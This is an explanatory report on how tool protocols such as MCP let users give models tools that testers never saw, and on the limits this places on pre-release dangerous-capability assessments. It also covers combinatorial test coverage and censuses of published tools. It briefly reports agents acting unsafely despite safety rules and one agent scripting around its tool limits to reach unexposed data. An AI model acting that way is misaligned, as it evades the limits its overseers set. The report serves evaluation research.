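# Tool protocols such as the Model Context Protocol and the limits of capability assessment before release

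## How tool protocols work and what a capability assessment measures

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as databases, email accounts, file stores, design programs and robots. The AI company Anthropic published it in November 2024, and within about a year most of the large AI products supported it. Before MCP, a developer who wanted a language model to use a company's ticketing system had to write a connector for that particular model and system. With MCP, the owner of the ticketing system writes one program that any application following the standard can use.

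This convenience complicates safety testing. Developers of the most capable models test them before release to find out whether they can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network or giving real help with a biological weapon. Developers have to give the model some set of tools for these tests, but after release, users can connect it to others, including tools that did not exist during testing. Whether this makes the test results misleading, and by how much, depends on how models use tools and what capability tests measure.

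### Tool calling and the price of connectors

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or look up a bank balance by itself. A tool is a function outside the model that performs such an action when the model calls it. The application that runs the model, called the host, places a description of each tool in the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it answers. To call a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and input values. The host runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that repeats this loop until it has finished a task.

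The technique reached a wide audience in June 2023 with OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). As the programmer Willison explained in *OpenAI* (2023), a blog entry from the day of the announcement, developers could now send the model descriptions of their functions in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The model replied with JSON that named a function, and the developer's code ran that function and passed back the result. OpenAI also offered a plug-in system for ChatGPT that year. Other companies had rival schemes, and a connector built for one did not work with another. As Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues point out in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), function calling standardised tool use only within a single vendor's products. MCP extended the same idea across vendors.

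Without a common standard, developers needed a separate connector for each pairing of application and system, so N applications and M systems required N × M connectors. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* gives the example of five AI applications and ten internal systems, which required fifty connectors, each with its own login method and ways of failing. Such connectors often broke when the next version of a model came out. Under a shared protocol, each application and each system implements the standard once, so in the ideal case fifteen implementations (N + M) replace the fifty connectors. @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* ("MCP is no longer anything special"), an article in the Japanese trade press, describes the total as approaching N + M rather than reaching it.

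Adding an eleventh system used to require five new connectors, one for each application. With MCP it requires only one, and the system's author does not need to know which applications will use it or which models they run. The number of possible pairings is still N × M, but MCP makes all of them available with N + M connectors. This creates a problem for people who test models, because a pairing can now exist without a developer having built it specifically and had the chance to try it first.

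### One exchange, step by step

Hosts include chat applications such as Claude Desktop and programming environments such as Visual Studio Code. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on its publisher's machines. The host contains a separate component, called a client, to handle messages with each server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the full layout, but a small invented example is enough to show the essentials.

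Suppose a courier firm publishes an MCP server in March. A customer adds it to an AI application whose model went through its safety tests in January. The client asks the server what it offers by sending a message named `tools/list`, and the server replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "redirect_parcel",
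        "description": "Send a parcel in transit to a new address.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "tracking_number": { "type": "string" },
            "new_address": { "type": "string" }
          },
          "required": ["tracking_number", "new_address"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public"
  }
}
```

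The host gathers such replies from every server the customer has connected and merges them into one list for the model. The customer types that she will be away on Friday and would like her parcel to go to her sister. The model's context now holds both her message and the description of `redirect_parcel`. The model selects the tool and fills in the two values, and the client sends the server this request (real ones also carry some metadata, such as the version of the protocol):

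```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "redirect_parcel",
    "arguments": {
      "tracking_number": "KX-48213",
      "new_address": "14 Mill Lane, Leeds"
    }
  }
}
```

The server changes the delivery and returns a line of text that confirms the change. If the parcel had already arrived, the server would have returned an error message, which the model could use to correct the request or explain the problem. Either way, the host adds the text to the context and the model writes its answer to the customer.

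The model's developer does not need to have heard of the courier. The host reads the list of tools while the application is running, and the model uses the descriptions as it would any other text, without being retrained. A model can therefore use a server that did not exist when its developer trained it or when testers assessed it.

The list can also change from day to day. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the current specification that governs these messages, allows a server to change its tools and notify hosts that have subscribed to such notices. The number 300000 in the courier's reply is a hint that the host can reuse the list for that many milliseconds, or five minutes, before asking again. The list may also depend on the permissions of whoever requests it, so that an administrator gets tools that an ordinary employee does not. A tester who tried another server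 in January on a trial account would not have seen the tools it offered in June, and might not have seen those a paying customer had in January.

Because all the tools are merged into one list, an agent can pass the output of one publisher's tool to another's, even if the two publishers have never dealt with each other. The host largely decides what checks, if any, come between the model's request and the action. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it does not prescribe how users interact with tools.

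### Two years of MCP

David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed the protocol to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and the company released it on 25 November. Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Git, Postgres and Puppeteer. Puppeteer, which controls a web browser, gave MCP users a general-purpose tool from the first day. Unlike the others, it opens an unconstrained environment instead of performing a fixed operation.

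OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025 and Google announced its support in April. The March 2025 version of the specification added remote servers and an authorisation system. According to GitHub, most servers had until then run on the user's own machine, which made them inconvenient to install and limited their use in companies. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had co-founded. The project's announcement, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported 10,000 active MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the applications that could use them. Google had meanwhile launched a complementary standard, Agent2Agent, which lets agents find and communicate with each other.

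The largest technical change came on 28 July 2026. Earlier versions opened each connection with a handshake, after which a server could keep a session open and store data about it. The new version, presented in Model Context Protocol (2026), is stateless, which means that each request carries everything the server needs to process it and any copy of the server can answer. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the model a short identifier, which the model passes back with the next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the identifier is in the model's context and the model can carry it from one tool to another. Publishers can now run MCP servers on ordinary web infrastructure, which makes it cheaper to offer one to many users.

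Published figures for the protocol's growth differ. On the day of the July release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads, while the project's own post reported close to half a billion. The maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) give the fullest series in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. They count downloads of the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build hosts and servers, but include C# and Rust only where monthly data exist. Monthly downloads rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. The running total passed 5 billion, including over 4.5 billion in the second year.

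These download counts show that programmers use MCP heavily and that use has risen roughly eightfold in a year. They are a poor guide to how many tools exist or how many people use them, because automated systems download the same library again each time they rebuild software, and one company can generate many downloads without publishing a new tool.

### What testers measure

A capability assessment tests, usually before release, whether a model can do something dangerous or significant. It measures what the model is able to do rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use.

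Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network without expert help. The developer sets a threshold, such as success on half of a set of simulated networks, at which it will treat the model as dangerous. Its testers put the model into a scaffold, the software that supplies a model's prompts, memory, tools and control loop. They choose a test tool set, perhaps a command line on an isolated machine with the usual security programs installed. Then they run the model against each network several times and count the successes.

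The count depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. (MCP's documents use the same word for a server's request for more information from the user.) A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed after the testers rewrite its instructions, give it more time, let it try twenty times or train it not to refuse. Better tools can have the same effect, so choosing the test tool set is part of elicitation. A model that breaks into the networks has therefore shown that it has the ability, but a failure can mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the setup in which the ability would have appeared.

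Some notation keeps the pieces apart. Write C(m, s, T, e) for the success rate that model m reaches with scaffold s, tool set T and elicitation effort e. The testers measure this at one point:

C₀ = C(m, s₀, T₀, e₀)

The developer, though, has to decide about everything that users will do with the model while it is in service. The relevant quantity is the highest success rate that anyone reaches with the scaffolds, tools and effort available in that period. Call it C\*. If the threshold is τ, the assessment gave a false all-clear when

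C₀ < τ ≤ C\*

MCP most obviously affects T, because it widens the choice of tool sets after testing ends. A wider choice cannot lower C\*, because users can leave new tools unconnected, but it does not necessarily raise C\* either. A particular user's results can still get worse if they connect so many tools that the model picks the wrong ones.

MCP servers can also supply things outside T. One is what the Model Context Protocol overview calls prompts, which are reusable templates such as a set of worked examples for the model to follow. A newer feature, which the project released in a test version in October 2026, lets a server supply "skills", which are written guidance, such as step-by-step workflows, that the model loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public test of the feature in the company's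 own products that November. The e-commerce company Shopify uses it to help the model design and update a merchant's online shop from start to finish. Skills update with the server, and the user doesn't have to install anything. In a capability assessment, such instructions are part of the scaffold and of elicitation, and testers spend much of their effort getting them right. After release, third parties can also write them for the tasks they know best.

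### More tools, more capability, wrong assessments

People who worry about MCP and testing often argue that the tests are unreliable because the number of published tools is growing. That conclusion depends on two intermediate steps, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

A count of published tools is of little use without a count of the distinct functions they perform. A distinct function is one operation on one kind of resource, however many tools perform it. If ten courier firms each publish a tool for redirecting parcels, there are ten tools but only one function. A count can also understate what tools can do, because a single tool may allow an enormous range of actions. One example in the MCP specification is a tool named `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database query the model writes.

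Whether a new tool lets a model do more depends on what the model could already do. A model's reachable actions are those it can take through tools that are connected to it or available to be connected. An agent with a web browser and the customer's password could already have redirected her parcel through the courier's website. The new tool saves that agent time and probably prevents some mistakes, which may well matter over a long task, but it adds no reachable action, as it would for a model that had only a calculator. Robots are a harder case. Soria Parra and Delimarsky describe a server through which an agent can direct anything from robot dogs to industrial machines. An agent can't move a robot arm from a command line on an isolated test machine, but with a command line on the robot's own network it could probably send the same instructions without MCP. The agent in the test lacked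 access to a robot. Much of what MCP servers provide is this kind of access, whether to a mailbox, a payment account or a company's files, with the user's permission already in place.

An assessment was wrong only if the gain from a new tool is in the capability the threshold covers and is large enough to cross the threshold. Being able to redirect parcels has no bearing on whether a model can break into networks, although it might matter for a fraud threshold. Suppose the model broke into 20 per cent of the simulated networks in the tests, and the threshold was 50 per cent. If a security tool published in the spring raises the model's success rate to 35 per cent, the model can do much more than the testers saw, but the verdict still stands. If the tool raises it to 55 per cent, the verdict was wrong. A developer that expects better tools can allow for them by acting at 30 per cent instead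 of 50, but to choose a sensible margin it would need to know how much new tools usually add.

Tools would not cause every such failure. Users also write better scaffolds and spend more on computing, and a model may have been capable of more than the testers found, even with the tools they gave it. To isolate the effect of tools, an experimenter has to hold everything else fixed and compare C(m, s₀, T₁, e₀) with C(m, s₀, T₀, e₀), where T₁ is the test tool set plus the additions. Testers can also overestimate what most customers could get out of a model, for example by giving it a command line and unlimited attempts.

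The question about MCP is then whether, for a given model and threshold, tools that appear after the tests raise C\* above the threshold when the tests had put the model below it, and whether such tools arrive faster than developers can revise and rerun their tests. The answer depends partly on how the developer worded its conclusion. The statement "The model broke into 20 per cent of the networks with a command line" stays true whatever tools people publish later, whereas "The model cannot break into a company network" is a prediction about tools that nobody has written yet.

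## Theory: counting reachable actions and the tests that would cover them

Testers can't test a tool before it exists, but they can calculate how many combinations of tools they would face and the fewest tests that could cover them. Both numbers vary enormously depending on what is counted and how many tools a model can have available at once.

### Tools, affordances and reachable actions

Stein (2026), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's tools define its action space, the set of actions it can take in the world. Stein distinguishes action space from autonomy, which is how far an agent proceeds without human direction, and from goal complexity, which is how well it pursues a distant objective through many steps. Autonomy depends on how the user has configured the agent, and goal complexity depends mainly on the model and its memory.

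Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. According to Stein, general-purpose action tools, such as one that clicks a mouse in any program, enlarge the action space most, and the risk grows in high-stakes work such as moving money. Stein also records where people use a tool and whether AI helped to write it. These attributes describe the whole supply of tools rather than one agent. AI authorship affects how fast that supply can grow, because agents can write tools for other agents without waiting for a programmer.

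One of Stein's examples complicates the claim that tools define the action space. ChatGPT can reach the same Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if it has the user's login, or by running code if it has an API token (a key that identifies a program to a service). An agent's possible actions therefore depend on its permissions as well as its tools, so counting its tools is not enough to count its actions.

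*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research a year before MCP existed, draws a finer distinction between absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. It uses "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances at all. A chatbot saved in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, although nobody can talk to it until someone loads it. Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now, so a model without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web. Reachable capabilities also include what the system could do with affordances it can obtain from its present position. The paper's example is GPT-4, which might fail to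 add two six-digit numbers by itself but could use a browser to find an online calculator.

Giving a model more affordances increases its contextual and reachable capabilities but not its absolute capabilities. An ideal test of absolute capabilities would therefore stay valid however many MCP servers people published. But testers have to choose particular affordances to give the model, so, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge, a model that fails a test may still have the capability.

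MCP also fits awkwardly into Sharkey and colleagues' scheme. They recommend an audit whenever somebody proposes to change a system's affordances, including by adding plug-ins. When a courier firm publishes a server and a customer connects it, neither has a proposal to send to an auditor. They also count prompts and reference databases as parts of the system, so changing those can change its absolute capabilities. Their example is a model that learns to attack computers from software documentation in its prompt. An MCP server supplies both a function and text that explains how to use it, so connecting one can change a system's affordances and its absolute capabilities at the same time.

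Permissions also belong in the definition of reachable actions. Let A(T, P) be the set of actions that tools T will carry out under permissions P, singly or in sequence. An agent's reachable actions are A(T⁺, P⁺), where T⁺ and P⁺ contain the tools and permissions it has now and any that it or its user could add. An action is reachable if the tools would perform it when called correctly, regardless of the model's skill. The success rate C measures how often a given model calls them correctly.

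### From thousands of pairs to billions

The argument that tests cannot keep up starts from the fact that agents can combine tools. A tool that reads medical records and a tool that posts to a public website are each useful, but an agent with both can publish a patient's file. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this.

A test set of 220 tools, the size of the public benchmark MCP-Atlas, contains 220 × 219 / 2 = 24,090 pairs. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, sorted published MCP tools into 58,915 distinct functions, which form 1,735,459,155 pairs. If each of the 220 tools performed a different function, the test set would contain about one function in 268 but only one pair in 72,000. The gap widens quickly because doubling the number of functions roughly quadruples the number of pairs.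 Some tasks require three tools, and 58,915 functions form about 34 trillion triples.

These figures are correct, but they would measure the tester's work only if each combination needed a test of its own.

### Covering many pairs with few tests

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A program with fifty on-off settings has more than a quadrillion configurations, and settings that work separately can fail together. Engineers therefore look for a small set of configurations in which every combination of values for any two settings appears at least once. This set is called a covering array. Covering arrays are the most common kind of test suite in this branch of testing, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

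For tools, each row of the array is a configuration to test and each column is a tool, which is either connected (1) or not (0). Any two columns must show all four combinations: both tools, neither tool, and each one without the other. Six configurations achieve this for ten tools, out of 1,024 possible ones:

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
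| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first configuration leaves out every tool, which covers the "neither" case for every pair. Each tool appears in exactly three of the other five configurations, with a different set of three for each tool. Any two sets of three drawn from five must overlap, so every pair of tools appears together at least once. Because the sets differ and are the same size, each tool in a pair also appears somewhere without the other.

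Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives this method for any number of configurations and traces its history. Alfréd Rényi solved the problem for even numbers of configurations, and Gyula Katona and the pair Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer independently solved it for all numbers. Sarkar and Colbourn (2016), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, state the theorem in a convenient form. For k tools, the minimum is the smallest N that satisfies

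k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a (the success rate, also written C, is a different quantity) and ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Eleven configurations serve up to 210 tools and twelve serve up to 462, so a set of 220 needs twelve. Nineteen serve 43,758 and twenty serve 92,378, so all 58,915 functions need only twenty. As the number of functions doubles, the number of configurations rises by about one.

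Larger combinations need more configurations, but still surprisingly few. Suppose a tester tosses a coin to decide whether to connect each tool. Each configuration then has a one-in-eight chance of covering a particular combination of three tools, so N configurations all miss it with probability (7/8)ᴺ. Once N is large enough that the expected number of missed combinations falls below one, some set of N configurations must miss none. Sarkar and Colbourn give this reasoning as a general formula. By that formula, 249 configurations are enough to cover every triple among 58,915 functions, and about 4,030 are enough for every combination of six. The six-way figure matters because, in earlier research on real software that Sarkar and Colbourn cite, tests of all six-way combinations would have found every fault in the systems examined, compared with about 70 per cent for tests of all pairs and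 90 per cent for tests of all triples.

Agents may not follow the same pattern. A software fault usually appears every time its conditions are met, whereas an agent may succeed on one attempt in five, so each configuration needs repeated runs. Ten runs of each of twenty configurations is still only 200 runs, so the billions of pairs do not by themselves make testing impractical.

### When only a hundred tools fit

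The problem is how many tools these arrays connect at once. A nonempty configuration connects 120 tools on average in the array for 220 tools, and about 31,000 in the array for 58,915 functions. If each description took 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), those 31,000 descriptions alone would take about three million tokens. Some hosts fetch descriptions only when the model needs them, which reduces the problem, but many still send the full list with every request.

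Suppose that a model can hold at most 100 tools. The tester now wants a covering design, a collection of sets of fixed size in which every pair appears together at least once. Gordon, Kuperberg and colleagues, in *Asymptotically optimal covering designs*, set out the basic lower bound. A configuration of 100 tools contains 4,950 pairs, so covering all the pairs takes at least

C(58915, 2) / C(100, 2) ≈ 350,600

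configurations. A slightly better bound, which they credit to Schönheim, comes from following a single tool. It has to meet 58,914 others, at most 99 at a time, so it must appear in at least 596 configurations. Multiplying that by 58,915 tools and dividing by 100 places gives 351,134. A theorem by Vojtěch Rödl shows that, for sets of a fixed size, the best designs come proportionally ever closer to the basic bound as the number of tools grows, so cleverness will not reduce the figure much.

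| | 220 functions | 58,915 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24,090 | 1,735,459,155 |
| Configurations for every present-or-absent combination of two, with about half the tools connected | 12 | 20 |
| Configurations to bring every pair together, with at most 100 tools connected | 7 | at least 351,134 |

A tester can cover the smaller set with seven configurations by dividing the tools into seven groups of at most 32 and connecting three groups at a time, so that every two groups are connected together once. For the larger set, the number of configurations grows with the square of the number of functions, as the number of pairs does. Each new function published after the tests adds 596 configurations if the tester wants to test it with each of the old ones.

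Testing even 351,134 configurations might be affordable. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) ran agents with MCP tools on office software at an average cost of 11 to 58 cents per task, depending on the model. At those prices, running one task in each configuration would cost between $39,000 and $204,000. Tests of dangerous capabilities use longer and more expensive tasks, but the leading developers could pay many times that sum.

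### Present together and used together

Running these tests would tell a tester less than the word "covering" suggests. In ordinary software testing, every setting in a configuration is in force while the program runs, but an agent with 100 tools connected may use three of them and ignore the rest. The design guarantees only that any two tools are connected together in at least one test. The tester finds out what an agent can do with both only if the task calls for both.

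A task that needs five tools exercises ten pairs of tools, so one such task per configuration would cover ten of its 4,950 pairs. Covering every pair among 58,915 functions would take at least 174 million five-tool tasks. With two-tool tasks, it would take 1.74 billion, and attempting each one once would cost roughly $190 million to $1 billion. Someone would also have to write the tasks and a way to score them.

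Agents can also combine the same tools in many ways, which no count of tool pairs captures. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, kept the tools and environments of three safety benchmarks fixed and looked for unsafe behaviour that the benchmarks had not covered. They used a language model to write new chains of tool calls and new situations for them, such as a company's finance chief running payroll or a charity's treasurer paying out grants. They then turned each benchmark's own cases into short safety rules and added the rules to the agent's instructions. The agent still did something unsafe in more than 20 per cent of the new cases. Some of these failures may reflect a model that ignored a rule rather than a gap in the benchmark, particularly as the main experiments used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini. The study also concerns what agents tend to do rather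 than the most they can do. It does show that an agent with the same tools can behave very differently under different requests.

A tester who covers the combinations still doesn't know what will happen in the ones left out. *TestifAI* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier combinatorial tests for neural networks, which aimed at diverse inputs and good coverage but did not predict how the factors would interact.

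However, hardly any of the 1.74 billion pairs matter for a given threshold. Redirecting a parcel and folding a protein, for example, have nothing to do with each other or with breaking into a network. If 300 functions were relevant to network attacks, they would form 44,850 pairs, and a developer could write and run a task for a good share of those. Choosing the 300 is difficult because a relevant tool can look harmless. A tool that reads staff calendars, for instance, could show when the security team is away. Because counting treats all pairs alike, it greatly overstates the work for a tester who already knows which functions matter, and it doesn't help other testers find them.

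### The argument from the command line

These counts may not matter if the test tool set includes a command line with internet access. Most MCP servers are fairly simple programs that pass instructions to services that already have an API, the interface other programs use to send them instructions. An agent with a command line can send the same instructions itself. It can look up the documentation, write a script that uses several services, and correct the script when it fails. If a service has a website but no API, the agent can install a browser and control it with code.

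The argument applies even to an MCP server that offers something new. The server responds to any program that sends it a properly formed request, and the agent can write that request as easily as it writes other text. It can often download the server's code and run a copy. So if T₀ contains a command line with internet access, and N is any set of newly published tools that work over the internet, then under the same permissions

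A(T₀ ∪ N, P) = A(T₀, P)

The two sides are equal, so the new tools have added nothing to what the agent can reach. The test tool set already includes the billions of pairs, because a script can call any two services in sequence. On this view, MCP adds only convenience, and a developer who has properly tested a model with a command line has no reason to retest it each time someone publishes a server.

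Programmers who build agents have made this case on practical grounds. Zechner (2025) argues that agents write code and run Bash, a common command-line language, well enough that many jobs do not need an MCP server. Command-line programs can also send results directly to one another, while the results of an MCP call normally pass through the model's context first.

The best evidence comes from Bechard and colleagues at the software company ServiceNow, who gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms. Four leading models of early 2026 completed 33 to 39 per cent of the tasks with the platforms' openly available MCP servers. The same models completed 73 to 79 per cent with only a command line and files. On the ServiceNow platform, the 83 narrow MCP tools offered no way to do 210 of the 330 tasks. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering,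 so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The gap between the MCP agents and the others was smallest on a platform with just seven MCP tools, each of which worked on every type of record.

An agent given a single tool for sending any request to the API recovered nearly all of the difference, so the command line itself was not essential. Counting tools by name would treat this as one tool against 83. The narrow catalogues also allowed more than their tool lists suggested. On twelve tasks, an agent used its permitted tools to create a script on the platform's own server, then ran it to get data that none of the tools exposed.

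Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found much the same on a smaller scale. Their agents had to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, edit a file and propose the change. Two scaffoldings that cannot use MCP completed every run in the main experiment, though one failed once when the researchers repeated the experiment. They conclude that MCP is unnecessary for such work when the service already has a mature command-line program.

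That limit matters because the command line can include everything else only if most MCP tools have command-line equivalents. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) reports the converse, that most command-line tools now have MCP equivalents, and says the two approaches differ in the kind of access they give rather than in breadth. Bechard and colleagues found exceptions to command-line coverage even on well-documented platforms, including a drag-and-drop editor for automated workflows, which the public API does not expose, and a feature that lets an administrator act as a different user. The second takes two clicks in a browser, but agents with only a command line failed at it every time.

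### Credentials, data, devices and money

The equation assumes the same permissions on both sides, but an MCP server often comes with the user's permission already in place, and a command line without the credentials cannot replace it. To keep their comparison clean, Alier Forment and colleagues removed the GitHub credentials from the agent's command line for the runs with MCP. The usual GitHub program then stopped working, although the agent still had the program and an internet connection. Bechard and colleagues, who gave their agents credentials, also regard the credential as the meaningful point of control.

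The same goes for private files and paid services. An agent can find a laboratory's order page from a command line, but it needs an account and money to place the order. To operate a robot or a drone, the agent also needs a connection to the machine.

If a server brings a permission p with it, the agent gains exactly what it would have gained from p and a command line:

A(T₀ ∪ N, P ∪ {p}) = A(T₀, P ∪ {p})

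The argument from the command line therefore still explains the gain, which comes from the permission and not the protocol, but it gives less reassurance about the assessment. If the testers used an isolated machine with no mailbox, money or internet connection, their P and even their T₀ were much smaller than those an ordinary customer provides.

Testers can make up part of the difference with simulations. A fake mailbox or a payment account with pretend money lets them see whether the model could exploit a real one, which is close to what Sharkey and colleagues mean by an absolute capability. A few well-chosen simulations may represent a very large number of services, because reading one company's mail is much like reading another's. Laboratory equipment and robots are harder to simulate accurately.

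### Reliability and cost

Two tool sets that reach the same actions can still give different success rates. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, offered models the same actions as MCP tools and as typed commands, and ran both through the same software. On a simulated household task, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands. In a simulated web shop, it scored 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands. They tested modest models, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the form of a tool. But the better form differed between the two tasks, so nobody can infer C from A(T, P) or tell in advance which form will help.

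Small differences in reliability compound over long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, an agent working from the command line gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The agent succeeds in 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent, of attempts. A purpose-built tool that raises the reliability of each step to 99 per cent raises the success rate to about 61 per cent. If the assessment used a threshold of 50 per cent, the tool would change the result without making any new action reachable. Real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, which weakens the effect, so its size has to be measured.

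Cost works in a similar way, since an attack that is possible at $10,000 an attempt becomes a different sort of threat at $10. Here too, theory doesn't predict whether the protocol will raise or lower the figure. In thirteen paired comparisons by Alier Forment and colleagues, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as much input text as the command-line run, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same setup.

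Theory can establish how many combinations exist, how few configurations could contain them, and that a narrow tool adds no reachable actions where a general-purpose tool has the same permissions. It cannot establish how much a new tool raises the success rate on a dangerous task, whether pairs of tools account for most of the gain as pairs of settings do for most software faults, or whether a simulated mailbox is a fair substitute for a real one. An experiment to test the argument from the command line would start with an agent that already has a command line, internet access and the relevant credentials, then add the specialised tools and record which tools the agent calls. In an early trial by Alier Forment and colleagues, only six of 21 runs with an MCP server attached relied on its tools alone, and telling the agent to use them made little difference. Without a record of tool calls,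 an experimenter could easily conclude that the new tools were useless when the agent had never tried them.

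## Censuses of published tools

The 58,915 functions used in the calculations above come from one of four large attempts to count the servers and tools people have published for agents. The totals range from about 8,000 to 124,000 servers and from 177,000 to 1.3 million tools. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

### Four counts

Nobody has to register an MCP server to publish it. Publishers put the code on GitHub or a package index, or run the server on their own machines, and advertise it in whichever directories they like. Researchers therefore start a census from searches and directories, then have to remove entries that aren't servers and merge duplicates.

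Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) crawled six directories in the summer of 2025 for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They collected 17,630 listings and kept 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). Their rules excluded placeholders, templates, abandoned projects, and unmodified copies of other people's repositories. In a manual check of 500 entries, the rules identified invalid servers with 93.5 per cent accuracy. The team did not count the tools on each server.

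Stein counted tools by searching GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is a user's bookmark, and adding servers from a directory called Smithery. A language model then checked that each candidate was a server and extracted the tools from its README, the introductory document that comes with the code. He excluded servers whose README did not clearly describe any tools. These steps reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, with 177,436 tools, by February 2026.

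In May 2026, the AI company Cohere merged seven directories into a dataset called the Agentic Task Ecosystem. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, with names and descriptions taken from the directories' listings. Its coverage is good but incomplete, as it includes 85 per cent of the 56,053 distinct servers in MCPZoo, a collection other researchers made for security work.

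Tang and colleagues, whose map of the functions is called MCPacific, carried out the most extensive census. They gathered 414,733 listings from 17 marketplaces, six of them Chinese. Removing listings without usable code and merging the rest left 124,267 projects. They then searched the source code, rather than relying on descriptions, using programs that recognise how tools are declared in each of seven programming languages. They found 1,328,233 tools in 110,482 projects.

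| Census | Date | Where the tools come from | Servers | Tools | Tools per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | July to September 2025 | not counted | 8,060 | – | – |
| Stein | February 2026 | README files | 19,388 | 177,436 | 9.2 |
| Cohere | May 2026 | directory listings | 123,069 | 696,291 | 5.7 |
| Tang and colleagues | published October 2026 | source code | 110,482 | 1,328,233 | 12.0 |

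The censuses by Cohere and by Tang and colleagues started from almost the same number of servers, but one includes nearly twice as many tools as the other. Marketplaces rarely list every tool a server offers, so a count based on listings is too low. A count based on source code may be too high, because code can declare tools that the finished server never enables.

Tang and colleagues used a language model to group tools by function. The model proposed categories for a sample of tools, tested them on a second sample and revised them until nearly every tool clearly fitted one. They repeated this within each category until the tools in each of the lowest-level groups all did the same job. This sorted 953,172 tools into 58,915 functions. In a check of 200 tools, another language model judged 87 per cent to be in the right function and 85 per cent of the pairs drawn from the same function to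 be comparable. It agreed with two of the researchers on about 95 per cent of the questions they also answered.

### How fast the supply grows

Growth rates are only meaningful when the counts come from the same method. By Stein's method, the number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. It doubled about every two and a half months, and an average of about 13,000 new tools appeared each month.

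Even this series has a flaw, because Stein read each README only once and dated every tool by when its server was created. If a server started with three tools in January 2025 and had twenty by the time he read its README in October, all twenty count towards January. That makes growth look slower than it was. Servers deleted before the count are missing from the early months, which makes growth look faster.

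Comparing Stein's census with that of Tang and colleagues is a misleading way to measure growth, because their methods differed. It is mostly a coincidence that Tang and colleagues found 7.5 times as many tools, close to the roughly ninefold increase that eight more months at Stein's pace would have produced by October 2026. They counted 5.7 times as many servers, largely because they did not require a star or a clear README and searched many more marketplaces. They also found 1.3 times as many tools per server, having read the code. Stein's search had already found 73,338 candidates in February, including some duplicates. Comparing Cohere's 123,069 servers in May with the 124,267 projects of MCPacific would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that people had almost stopped publishing servers.

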